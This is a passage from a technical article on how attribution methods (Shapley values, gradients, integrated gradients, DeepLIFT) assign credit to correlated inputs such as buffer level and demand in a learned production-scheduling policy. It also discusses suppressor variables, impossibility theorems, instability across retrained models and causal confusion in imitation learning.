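Marginal values also depend on the reference data, but in a less misleading way. In the linear case, they depend only on the means of that data. If the plant starts to hold more stock and the average buffer rises by half of its old standard deviation, the buffer's marginal value in this state rises from 1.5 to 2.0, because the policy's unchanged output is now further from the average output. Demand's marginal value stays at zero under any reference data. Two sets of marginal scores are therefore comparable if the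 analyst computes both against the same fixed log. A fixed log also stops conditional scores from drifting, but they still give credit to variables the policy does not use.

### Treating buffer and demand as one player

A player in Shapley's formula can be a group of variables that become known together, rather than a single variable. This idea goes back at least to Quantitative Input Influence, a 2016 framework by Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick that covers both single inputs and groups. For the Miele policy, the obvious way to group the variables is by product, with each group containing one product's two demand figures, buffer duration and flag. With the fill level as a separate player, there are nine players instead of 33 and only 512 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all.

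Grouping a product's buffer and demand removes the need to split credit between them. In the linear example, the group gets 1.5 under both the marginal and the conditional method. A marginal calculation also no longer pairs one state's buffer with another state's demand for the same product, so its queries exclude the impossible combination of 100 and 100. Grouping works for duplicates too. If the buffer figure and its duplicate form one group, the scores return to 0.40 for the buffer and 0.30 for demand, as if the duplicate weren't there.

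The two methods agree on every group only if the groups are independent of one another. On a line with one pre-assembly station, the groups remain correlated because the stock of product 8 runs down while the station makes product 5. Marginal queries can also still describe impossible states. If product 5 was the last type made in the state being explained and product 8 was the last in the state that supplies the other groups, the combined state marks both products as the last one made. Its fill level will usually contradict its stocks as well. An analyst could put all eight flags into one group of their own, but this would separate each flag from its product.

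*True to the Model or True to the Data?* ends by suggesting a different remedy, which is to re-express the model in terms of independent underlying factors. On the line, these might be orders and stock, with the formula for net demand treated as part of the function. The score for stock would then include its effect through net demand, so it would be closer to a measure of plant influence than of input influence. However, orders and stock are not fully independent, since a surge of orders empties the buffer.

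A group score can't show which of its members the policy uses. The demand rule and the buffer rule both give the pair 1/2 in the two-state log, so an engineer can't use the score to find out whether a faulty buffer sensor would mislead the scheduler. The score can also hide influence. For the rule that adds net demand and buffer level, the pair gets zero because −1/4 and +1/4 cancel, yet overwriting either number alone can change the action. Detecting this influence requires changing one member of the group while holding the other fixed. If the two are linked by arithmetic, that means giving the policy a state that the plant can't produce under its current orders.

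## What gradient methods measure when inputs move together

A gradient is the slope of the policy's output when one input changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Software for training neural networks already computes slopes, so one backward pass through the Miele policy's network gives the slopes of one action's score with respect to all 33 inputs. This doesn't require sampling coalitions or deciding what value an unknown variable would have had. But the slope for the buffer depends on which other quantities stay fixed, and whoever chose the list of inputs determined that, probably without thinking about explanations.

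### The formulas

In the table, f is one output of the policy, x is the current state and x′ is a baseline, a reference state to compare x with. The output is often an action's score before the network turns scores into probabilities, because a probability close to 1 barely changes even when its score rises steeply.

| Method | Score for input i | What stays fixed | Reference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
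| Gradient | ∂f/∂x_i at x | all other inputs, at their current values | none |
| Input x Gradient | x_i · ∂f/∂x_i at x | all other inputs, at their current values | none to choose, but zero acts as one |
| Integrated gradients | (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα | for each slope, all other inputs at their values at that point of the path | a baseline |
| DeepLIFT | m_i · (x_i − x′_i) | no single input; all of them move from baseline to current state at once | a baseline |
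| DeepSHAP | m_i · (x_i − E[x_i]), approximately | as for DeepLIFT | a background sample of states |

An example with one input shows how these methods' results can differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preference for making product 5 is f = max(0, 0.5n − 60), where n is net demand. At n = 200, the preference is 40 and the gradient is 0.5. Input x Gradient gives 200 × 0.5 = 100, which is more than the output itself. Integrated gradients with a baseline of n = 0 averages the slope over the path from 0 to 200. The slope is 0 up to n = 120 and 0.5 after that, so the average is 0.2 and the score is 200 × 0.2 = 40. DeepLIFT with the same baseline divides the output's total change by the input's total change, which also gives 0.2 and a score of 40. At n = 100, the gradient and Input x Gradient are both 0, although another 100 units of demand would raise the preference to 40.

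Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, which is the counterpart of efficiency for Shapley values. If an analyst averages the scores over several random baselines, the averaged scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output at those baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) sets out. A theorem cited by Janzing and colleagues supports the choice of a straight path by showing that no other single path guarantees equal scores for two inputs that the function treats alike and that have equal values in both the state and the baseline.

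DeepLIFT works backwards through the network one neuron at a time. It compares each neuron's activation in the current state with its activation at the baseline, and uses the ratio of output change to input change as a multiplier. Combining the multipliers along the connections gives the m_i in the table. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that one common version of the rule approaches integrated gradients as the steps between baseline and state become small. The two methods are not equivalent in general. Because DeepLIFT works with individual neurons, it can give different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function, whereas a function's slopes do not depend on how the network computes it. DeepSHAP uses the same multipliers to approximate Shapley values. Fischer and colleagues list DeepSHAP's dependence on the background sample as a limitation and cite evidence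 that larger samples make the scores more stable.

### A slope does not share out credit

For the linear policy f = w_b·b + w_d·d, the slopes are w_b and w_d regardless of the correlation between buffer and demand. In the earlier example, where the policy uses only the buffer (w_b = −1) and the state is b = −1.5, Input x Gradient and integrated gradients with the average state as its baseline both give 1.5 to the buffer and 0 to demand, the same as marginal Shapley values. The slopes have no correlation term like the one that gave demand a conditional Shapley value of 0.63, so they identify the input a linear policy uses even at a correlation of −0.9.

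Correlation affects gradient methods in less obvious ways. It determines whether the plant can move one input while holding the others fixed, and whether a path from a baseline passes through states the plant can reach. It also influences which slopes the network learns in training.

### Net demand and the sign of the buffer's slope

Suppose a policy's score for starting a lot of product 5 is 0.1·b + 0.5·n, where b is the buffer level and n is net demand, both in units. The weights are invented, and n stays positive throughout. The buffer's slope is +0.1, so a fuller buffer seems to make a new lot more attractive, which would be odd behaviour for a scheduler. However, net demand is gross demand D minus the buffer. Substituting n = D − b gives

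0.1·b + 0.5·(D − b) = 0.5·D − 0.4·b

and now the buffer's slope is −0.4. The policy has not changed, and it starts the same lots as before. The first slope holds net demand fixed and the second holds gross demand fixed.

Both slopes are correct. If an engineer overwrites the buffer figure with one that is 100 units lower, the score falls by 10. If someone takes 100 units off the shop floor, net demand rises by 100 and the score rises by 40. The slope of +0.1 therefore describes input influence, and −0.4 describes plant influence on the next decision. In the plant, the buffer can fall without changing net demand only if orders fall by the same amount at the same time.

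The chain rule of calculus connects the two. If s is the real stock, then

df/ds = Σ (∂f/∂x_i) · (dx_i/ds)

where the sum runs over all inputs that depend on the stock. Here it gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4. On the Miele line the sum would include the buffer duration, the fill level and both net demand figures for the product. Engineers who have the formulas for these inputs could compute it from ordinary gradients, though the result would hold only for small changes in stock.

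Attributions computed from the slopes also depend on the choice of input variables. With 100 units in the buffer and a net demand of 200, the policy's score is 110. Input x Gradient attributes 10 of this to the buffer and 100 to net demand. When gross demand replaces net demand as an input, the method attributes −40 to the buffer and 150 to gross demand. Both splits add up to 110, so the total gives no reason to prefer either one.

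Experiments on how the form of an input affects its attribution have mainly tested Shapley values. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on census data and replaced each person's exact age with a typical age for their age band. For one person, this moved age from the most important feature to the fifth, with the classifier unchanged. Across the experiments, age moved by up to 20 ranks. The researchers warn that a lender could use this step to hide its reliance on a protected attribute.

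Patel's follow-up (2026), *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found a smaller effect on rankings. Patel froze a random forest trained on income data, grouped age into bands in six different ways and explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people each time. KernelSHAP's scores vary slightly from run to run, but the score for age changed by more than this measured noise in all six cases. Depending on the bands, 45 to 94 per cent of people had a large change in that score while their predicted class stayed the same. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same.

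Grouping an input into bands also changes what the model receives. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, banding ages before they reach a frozen model is the same as explaining the original model for a person of a slightly different age, against a background of altered ages. Some of the effect in both studies may therefore come from the altered input rather than from how it is described. Replacing net demand with gross demand avoids this problem because it loses no information and leaves every output unchanged. The change of sign follows from algebra.

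### Where zero lies

A plain gradient depends on the unit of measurement. If the buffer stock is counted in lots of 50 instead of single units, its slope is 50 times as large, so comparing the slopes of a stock in units and a duration in hours means little. Input x Gradient removes this problem, because the input shrinks by the same factor as the slope grows. However, it still depends on where zero is, and a common way to prepare inputs for a network, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, moves zero to the mean.

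In an invented example, demand for a product is 10 units on 99 days out of 100 and 410 units on the remaining day, so the mean is 14. The policy's score for making the product rises by 0.01 for each unit of demand. On an ordinary day, Input x Gradient in raw units gives demand an attribution of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If the engineers standardise the input and adjust the network to compensate, zero stands for 14 units and the attribution becomes (10 − 14) × 0.01 = −0.04. Demand now appears to count against making the product, even though the policy's decision is the same.

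Standardising the inputs can also change their ranking. Suppose the buffer's fill level stays between 0.85 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.9, and the score rises by 1 for each unit of fill level. In raw units, the fill level's attribution is about 0.9 every day, while the demand's averages 0.14 over the 100 days. An engineer would conclude that the fill level matters far more, although it never moves the score by more than 0.1 and a surge in demand moves it by 4. With standardised inputs, the average size of the fill level's attribution is at most 0.05, against about 0.08 for the demand. Even then, the rare surge accounts for half of the demand's average, and someone who looks only at ordinary days would hardly notice that the policy responds to this demand.

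With integrated gradients, the analyst can keep the scores from changing when the inputs are rescaled. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), the method has this property if one shifts and stretches the input and the baseline together and adjusts the model to match. A default baseline of all zeros doesn't meet this condition because it stays at zero when the inputs are standardised. It describes an empty buffer with no demand in raw units, but an average plant in standardised units.

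### Baselines, paths and unvisited states

The choice of baseline can determine whether the buffer gets any credit. This example reuses the three rules for product 5 and the two-state log, in which one state has a buffer of 100 and a net demand of 200 and the other has these numbers swapped. A rule that jumps from 0 to 1 has no usable slope at the jump, so each rule here rises steeply but smoothly over a few units around its threshold. In the low-buffer state, all three outputs are flat at 1, so every slope is zero and neither the gradient nor Input x Gradient shows whether the buffer or the net demand led to the new lot. Integrated gradients gives the following scores.

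| The policy starts a lot if | Baseline is the other logged state: buffer | demand | Baseline is all zeros: buffer | demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| net demand is above 150 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| buffer level is below 150 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| net demand plus buffer level is above 250 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

With the other logged state as the baseline, the scores for the first two rules match the input that each rule uses. With an all-zero baseline, every input scores zero under the buffer rule, although the rule's decision depends entirely on the buffer. This happens because an empty buffer would also make the rule start a new lot, so the output is the same at both ends of the path and there is no difference to distribute among the inputs. Under the rule that uses the sum, demand scores twice as high as the buffer only because its value is twice as far from zero.

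Along the path between the two logged states, the buffer falls from 200 to 100 while net demand rises from 100 to 200, so their sum stays at 300. Every point on the path is a state that the plant could be in with a gross demand of 300. Integrated gradients therefore never evaluates the rule at the impossible combination of 100 and 100 that leads to the marginal Shapley values of −1/4 and +1/4. More generally, a linear formula that holds at both ends of a straight line holds everywhere along it, so a baseline taken from the log keeps net demand and the fill level consistent with the stocks.

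Other inputs do not have this protection. Halfway between a state where the last product made was type 5 and one where it was type 8, both flags equal 0.5. Buffer duration is roughly stock divided by the rate of consumption, and a straight line between two states does not preserve that ratio. The average state has a similar drawback as a baseline because its flags are fractions.

A path through possible states also leaves some problems. Each slope along it measures the effect of changing one input slightly while the others stay fixed, which is a step off the path. If the inputs always moved together in training, the training data may not determine those slopes. Like the group score, the zeros for the sum rule also don't show the input influence of either number.

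### Suppressor variables

Training can give a large slope to an input that is unrelated to the quantity the policy needs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model predicts a target Y from two inputs, X₂, which is independent of Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best prediction is X₁ + X₂, because adding X₂ cancels the disturbance in X₁. X₂ is a suppressor variable, which means that it improves the prediction but is not informative about the target on its own.

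The rule that adds net demand and buffer level has this form, with gross demand as Y, net demand as X₁ and the buffer level as X₂. If gross demand and the buffer level were independent, the buffer level alone would not help predict gross demand. But a policy that depends on gross demand and receives net demand as input has to add the buffer level back, so its slopes for the two inputs are equal.

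Haufe and colleagues point out that changing X₂ in the world would not affect the model's output, because X₁ would change by the opposite amount. They cite such cases to question the notion of a model "using" a feature. The notion is still useful for a control policy if one specifies the kind of influence. Under this rule, the buffer figure has input influence, but the stock has no plant influence on the next decision.

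Sensors on process equipment could produce the same pattern. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes one measurement that contains a signal plus a disturbance and another that contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. If a pressure gauge drifted as the room warmed up and a second sensor tracked the drift, a controller might subtract the second reading from the first. The drift sensor's slope would then be as large as the gauge's, with the opposite sign, although the drift sensor carries no information about the pressure.

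The cancellation need not be perfect for the slope to be large. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for two inputs with partly correlated noise. The first input is the class label, −1 or 1, plus noise with standard deviation s₁. The second contains only noise, with standard deviation s₂. If the two noises have correlation c, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

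w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

so the suppressor's weight exceeds that of the informative input whenever |c|·s₁ is larger than s₂. The gradient, integrated gradients and both kinds of Shapley value generally give the suppressor a nonzero score when c is not zero. A method called Pattern, which uses the covariance between each input and the model's output, gives it exactly zero.

Pattern has the opposite fault when used to measure input influence. If buffer and demand have a correlation of −0.9, the score of the linear policy that uses only the buffer has a covariance of −1 with the buffer and 0.9 with demand. An engineer relying on Pattern would conclude that the policy uses both about equally.

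Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) had earlier tested the methods against a known answer in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class of an image affected pixels in the upper left and lower left, and an unrelated distractor affected pixels in the upper left and upper right. Linear classifiers trained on the images could therefore use the upper right to subtract the distractor from the upper left, and they were almost always correct when the signal was strongest.

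The researchers then measured how well each method ranked the class-related pixels above the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pattern's score approached 1 when the signal was strongest. SHAP did moderately well. LIME, which fits a small linear model to the outputs for altered copies of an input, levelled off at about 0.6. The gradient, LIME and SHAP all gave the upper right corner substantial average scores over many images.

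This result depends on the definition of the correct answer. In the test, a pixel counts as important only if it is statistically related to the class, which favours methods based on covariance. The classifiers did use the upper right corner, and overwriting those pixels would have changed their outputs. So the experiment is good evidence that a large gradient need not mean an input is informative, but it does not show that gradients misdescribe the model. Telling a suppressor from an informative input requires knowing how the inputs are related, because the same weights would combine separate pieces of information if the inputs were independent.

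### What a score can show about nearby states

An engineer who sees a positive score for the buffer may want to know what would happen if the buffer lost another 10 units. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods cannot guarantee a better answer than a coin toss. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

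- *Complete*: the scores add up to the difference between the current output and the average output at the baseline.
- *Linear*: if the function is a sum of separate functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get if its own function were explained alone.

Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values meet both conditions. Conditional Shapley values do not meet the second when inputs are correlated, because they can credit an input whose own function is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, but that isn't a reason to prefer them.

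The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline gives some weight to nearby values outside the range the engineer is asking about. Buffer duration and demand fit this well enough, but the Miele policy's flags do not, because they take only two values. The second is that the class of possible models includes ones that combine the behaviour in question inside the engineer's range with a piecewise linear function outside it. Moderately sized networks of ReLU units, a standard type of artificial neuron, satisfy this.

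Now take any two possible behaviours within the range, such as a preference that rises as the buffer falls and one that falls with it. A test is any procedure that looks at the scores and decides between the two behaviours. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

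specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every test. Someone who tosses a coin and ignores the scores achieves 0.5 for both, and no use of the scores can raise one without lowering the other.

The proof relies on being able to change the function far from the current state. Suppose the baseline is a buffer of 300 and the current buffer is 100. One policy's preference for making product 5 rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the buffer falls from 300 to 100, and it keeps rising below that. A second policy's preference also starts at 0, but it rises to 1.2 at a buffer of 120, drops back to 1 at 100 and keeps dropping. If the buffer is the only input, any complete method must give it a score of 1 for both policies, because both outputs increase by 1 between the baseline and the current state. Yet if the buffer fell by another 10 units, the first policy's preference would rise and the second's would fall.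 This example relies only on completeness, so it also applies to DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP.

The argument does not depend on correlation, so it also holds for independent inputs. The theorem rules out reliably inferring the model's behaviour near an input from the scores of a method that satisfies the theorem's two conditions. Integrated gradients satisfies both, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is misleading when it describes the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

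This is a worst-case result, so a particular trained policy might behave much better than the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They considered changes of up to a tenth of an input's range in either direction, and tested whether the scores showed if the output was sensitive to the input and if raising the input would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but not reliably. None of the datasets came from a control policy, though the tabular ones are similar in form to a list of plant variables.

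The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete and uses no baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes in an input, the gradient can identify without error whether the output is sensitive to that input. The more sharply the function bends, the smaller the change must be, and a change of one unit of stock may already be too large.

Direct queries escape it for a simpler reason. The theorem limits what someone can infer from the scores, whereas a query gives the policy the changed input and returns the output there, so behaviour near the baseline is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many queries are enough. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and the engineer wants to detect a change of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. A test with n randomly chosen values then never raises a false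 alarm and detects such a change with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an output change of 0.01 and an input change of up to 0.05, five queries are enough to detect the change more than 90 per cent of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply if several inputs may have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten inputs would require roughly 20,000.

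## Why equally good policies can rely on different variables

An engineer can test which inputs a trained network responds to, but the result applies only to that network. Another network, trained on the same orders and just as good at scheduling, may respond to different inputs. This can happen when two state variables are correlated, because a network may perform about equally well in training whichever one it uses.

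### When demand is exactly minus the buffer

This example returns to the linear policy, with standardised buffer level b and demand d for product 5, and assumes that d = −b in every state the plant visits. The table lists four possible scores for making product 5, with attributions for a state where b = −1.5 and d = 1.5. Input x Gradient and marginal Shapley values give the same attributions in this state.

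| Score | Gradient (buffer, demand) | Attribution to buffer | Attribution to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| −b | (−1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
| d | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.5 |
| (d − b)/2 | (−1/2, 1/2) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| b + 2d | (1, 2) | −1.5 | 3 |

All four scores equal −b whenever d = −b, so the four policies choose the same actions in every visited state and earn the same reward. Yet their gradients differ, and the buffer's slope even changes sign in the last row. In general, w_b·b + w_d·d equals (w_b − w_d)·b on these states, so the task determines the difference between the weights but not their sum.

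Under plain gradient descent, the starting weights determine the sum w_b + w_d. Each training step changes w_b in proportion to b and w_d in proportion to d, which is −b, so the changes cancel and the sum stays constant. Suppose training stops when w_d − w_b reaches 1. A run that starts with weights of 0.3 on the buffer and 0.5 on demand ends with −0.1 and 0.9. One that starts with −0.5 and −0.3 ends with −0.9 and 0.1. The first policy relies mostly on demand and the second mostly on the buffer, only because their random starting weights differed. In a larger network, the changes to the two incoming weights of each first-layer neuron cancel in the same way.

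Each row of the table correctly describes its own network, but no row is evidence about what the task requires. The task can be done with either variable or any suitable mixture of the two. If an engineer reads the second row and decides that the buffer sensor can wait for repair, the decision is sound for this network but may be a bad one after the next retraining.

Conditional Shapley values split the score equally in all four rows, as they always do at a correlation of −1, so they cannot distinguish these networks.

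### When the correlation is strong but imperfect

If demand and the buffer are not perfectly negatively correlated, the scores −b and d no longer always agree. They differ by b + d, whose mean square is 2(1 + r). At a correlation r of −0.95 this is 0.1, compared with a variance of 1 for either score, so a policy that uses the wrong variable makes mostly small errors in its score. If these errors rarely change an action, they have little effect on the reward.

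More data can separate the two variables only if they are not perfectly correlated, and the stronger the correlation, the more data it takes. In a linear regression with two positively correlated variables, the variance of the estimated difference between their effects grows as 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.99, the standard error is ten times what it would be for independent variables.

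Statisticians call a collection of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, a name that goes back to a 2001 paper by Leo Breiman. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) compared explanations across such models and found that the results depended on how they tuned the models and which measure of agreement they used.

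### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn the problem into a theorem about rankings. The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, and it concerns supervised models, which learn to predict known answers, rather than control policies. It ranks variables by a global attribution, such as the average absolute Shapley value over many cases. The definitions are:

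- *Faithful* to a model: the ranking puts one variable above another whenever the model's attribution for it is larger.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- *Complete*: for any two variables, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

The theorem assumes that for any two variables in a correlated group, the class contains one model with a larger attribution for the first and another with a larger attribution for the second. Under this assumption, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to every model. For example, a complete ranking of buffer and demand has to put one above the other, say buffer above demand. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model. But some model in the class has a larger attribution for demand, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

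The proof doesn't use correlation. It depends on the assumption that both kinds of model exist. When the variables are exactly collinear, the scores −b and d provide them. For weaker correlations, Caraker and colleagues argue that any random training procedure that treats two variables alike must sometimes favour one and sometimes the other, though they acknowledge that the step ruling out exact ties is informal. They also checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. That check confirms that the theorem follows from the assumption, but it can't show that models trained in practice satisfy it.

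According to the paper, the ranking of two equally important variables remains a coin flip even with unlimited data and perfect estimates, which also seems too strong. A linear regression on two imperfectly correlated variables has a single best fit, which gives the variables equal weights if they play equal roles. With unlimited data, they would therefore tie.

### How often retraining changes the ranking

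To test how often the assumption holds in practice, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They used XGBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of variables with an absolute correlation above 0.5, more than 10 per cent of the models disagreed with the majority about which variable ranked higher. By this criterion, 52 datasets, or 68 per cent, were unstable.

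The share of datasets with at least one unstable pair was 35 per cent for those with fewer than 20 variables and 93 per cent for larger ones. Some of that increase is automatic, because a dataset with more pairs has more chances to contain an unstable one. The researchers describe the overall figure of 68 per cent as a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often miss a pair whose true disagreement rate is 10 per cent. They put the chance of detecting such a pair at 32 per cent in one place and 60 per cent in another. The lower figure fits their rule, which requires at least three dissenting models out of 20. But the rule can also overcount, since a pair with a true rate of 5 per cent would cross the threshold about one time in 13, and one such pair among dozens is enough for a dataset to be counted as unstable.

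Giving each model a different split of the data can also inflate the figures. One breast cancer dataset has 30 variables and therefore 435 pairs. Of these pairs, 37 per cent were unstable when each of 50 models had its own split into training and test patients, compared with 23 per cent when all 50 used the same split. The researchers attribute the difference to the changing test patients, but the training patients changed too, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

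Correlation alone did not make the ranking of two variables unstable. Two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped order in 48 per cent of comparisons, while two others with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance swapped in 2 per cent. A set of loan records had correlated variables but no unstable pairs. For a scheduler, this suggests that the ranking of buffer and demand is most doubtful when their scores are similar.

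Neural networks resemble control policies more than decision trees do, and they did worse on the breast cancer data, with 87 per cent of pairs unstable across 20 networks. The researchers compare this with 37 per cent for XGBoost, but that figure came from the set-up with changing patients. They also used different attribution software, KernelSHAP for the networks and TreeSHAP for the trees.

KernelSHAP also adds noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that studies often mix disagreement between trained models with randomness in the estimator, which makes it unclear which one they have measured. Here the researchers separated the two by explaining one fixed network 20 times with different background samples. With 50 background cases, 11 per cent of pairs were unstable, and with 200, 4 per cent were. Most of the 87 per cent therefore comes from real differences between the networks.

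### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, is to train M models with different seeds, compute the attributions in each and take the mean:

average score of variable j = (1/M) × [φ_j(f₁) + … + φ_j(f_M)]

Two variables that play equal roles have the same expected average, so they should be tied in the ranking. With a finite number of models, their averages still differ a little. The researchers divide the mean difference between two variables by its standard error and call the pair tied if the result is below 1.96. This makes the ranking stable but leaves tied pairs unordered.

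The number of models needed depends on the pair. According to the paper's summary, averaging 25 models brings the disagreement rate below 1 per cent, but its comparison on synthetic data reports 3 to 4 per cent, down from 16 to 19 per cent for single models. For the hardest pair in the breast cancer data, averaging 25 models only reduced the rate from 45 to 30 per cent. The rate was zero with 50, but the study had only 50 models for this test, and by its formula about 120 are needed to reach 5 per cent. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), reports that the full procedure, which also selects models for diversity, raised a stability score from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast cancer data and from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house prices.

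Part of the instability in these experiments arises because XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, which policy networks don't do. When XGBoost splits on one of two correlated variables early, it captures most of their shared signal through that variable, and later trees gain little from splitting on the other. A neural network adjusts all its weights together, so the size of the effect in trees can't be used to estimate its size in a policy.

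Averaged attributions also describe what this kind of training tends to produce, not how a particular network behaves. If half the training runs produce −b and the other half produce d, the averaged attributions are 0.75 and 0.75, which is wrong for every network in the sample. An engineer who wants to know how the installed scheduler will react to a faulty buffer reading needs that scheduler's own scores. The researchers recommend single-model scores for debugging, with a warning.

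### Evidence from policies

The most direct evidence on policies comes from *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025), which uses a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The policy reads ten variables, including the taxi's position, the fuel level and the passenger's destination. The researchers computed an optimal policy and trained 100 networks to imitate it, changing only the random seed. They then compared the networks' behaviour exactly using model checking, which examines every reachable state.

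Eighty-two networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. The researchers ranked the ten variables for each network by gradient, aggregated over all states in the training data. The rankings differed, but mostly only slightly. In the 21 rankings the paper prints, the same variable always came first and the same one fifth, fuel was always second or third, and most changes were swaps between neighbours. The top variable was a flag for the end of the episode, when there is nothing left to decide, so a variable with a large gradient need not have much effect on behaviour.

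Five networks that behaved identically on five jobs performed differently on seven. One completed all seven jobs every time, one did so 94 per cent of the time, one 18 per cent, and two never did. The networks had been equivalent only in the states they could reach in the original task. Gross and colleagues did not show that the differences in attribution caused the differences in performance, or that correlation between the inputs caused either.

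These networks learned by imitation. Comparable tests of policies trained by reinforcement learning are hard to find and would be harder to run, because each policy gathers its own training data. In a loose parallel, *Why2Speak* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train action policies on the same objective with three seeds. A perturbation-based measure of what the behaviour depended on gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so its sign varied with the seed. The measure did not attribute behaviour to plant variables.

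The ten agents trained on one dataset for the Miele line don't test whether equally good policies can rely on different variables, because they did not behave alike. Fischer and colleagues explained only one agent for this line, so their scores can't show how much the reliance on buffer and demand varies between training runs.

### Causal confusion

Relying on the wrong variable does no harm while the correlation holds, but it can make a policy fail when the correlation breaks. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from camera images. The images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road the light comes on only after braking,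 so the network fails to stop for pedestrians. A network with the same design, trained on images without the dashboard, drives well.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of several standard control tasks and compared the resulting policies with ones given noise or nothing in its place. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When run on the tasks, the policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed altogether. In the video game Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the others but scored worse when they played. In an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, a network with access to the car's recent path also predicted the driver better but averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 without it.

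A scheduler trained on a human planner's records could fail this way. If the planner makes product 5 in long runs, the flag for the last product made predicts the next choice very well. A network that learned to repeat the last product would look accurate on the records but would never switch products on its own. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes such copying as the most frequent form of causal confusion. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reproduces the problem with irrelevant objects. A simulated robot was trained among six distracting cubes that never changed colour or position, then tested on whether it could still do its task after they changed.

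Reinforcement learning offers some protection against misleading correlations, because training rewards or penalizes the policy for the results of its own actions. A scheduler that never switched products, for example, would receive heavy penalties. But this doesn't protect against a misleading correlation that holds throughout training. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning also learn to rely on misleading cues about when to call an external tool.

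### Varying orders and stocks in training

An engineer who trains a policy in simulation can weaken a correlation by drawing the orders, starting stocks and machine speeds at random for each run, a technique called domain randomisation. If the correct score is −b but the policy uses d, weakening the correlation between b and d from −0.95 to −0.5 raises the policy's mean squared error from 0.1 to 1, so training has ten times as much error to correct. Varied orders also make the demand rule and the buffer rule behave differently in the invented example of product 5, but the reward can favour the better rule only if the difference affects idle time or setup effort.

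The nearest experimental support comes from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), in which a robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background tended to accompany the horizontal pull, and the policy learned to rely on the background. It succeeded in 44 per cent of trials. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, it succeeded in 84 per cent. They changed recorded examples rather than a simulator, but this also worked by making the misleading variable a worse predictor.

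Training on more varied states doesn't help an imitator if the planner it copies acted on information missing from the imitator's inputs. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that methods for widening coverage change which states count in training, but not the observed relationship between the imitator's inputs and the expert's actions.

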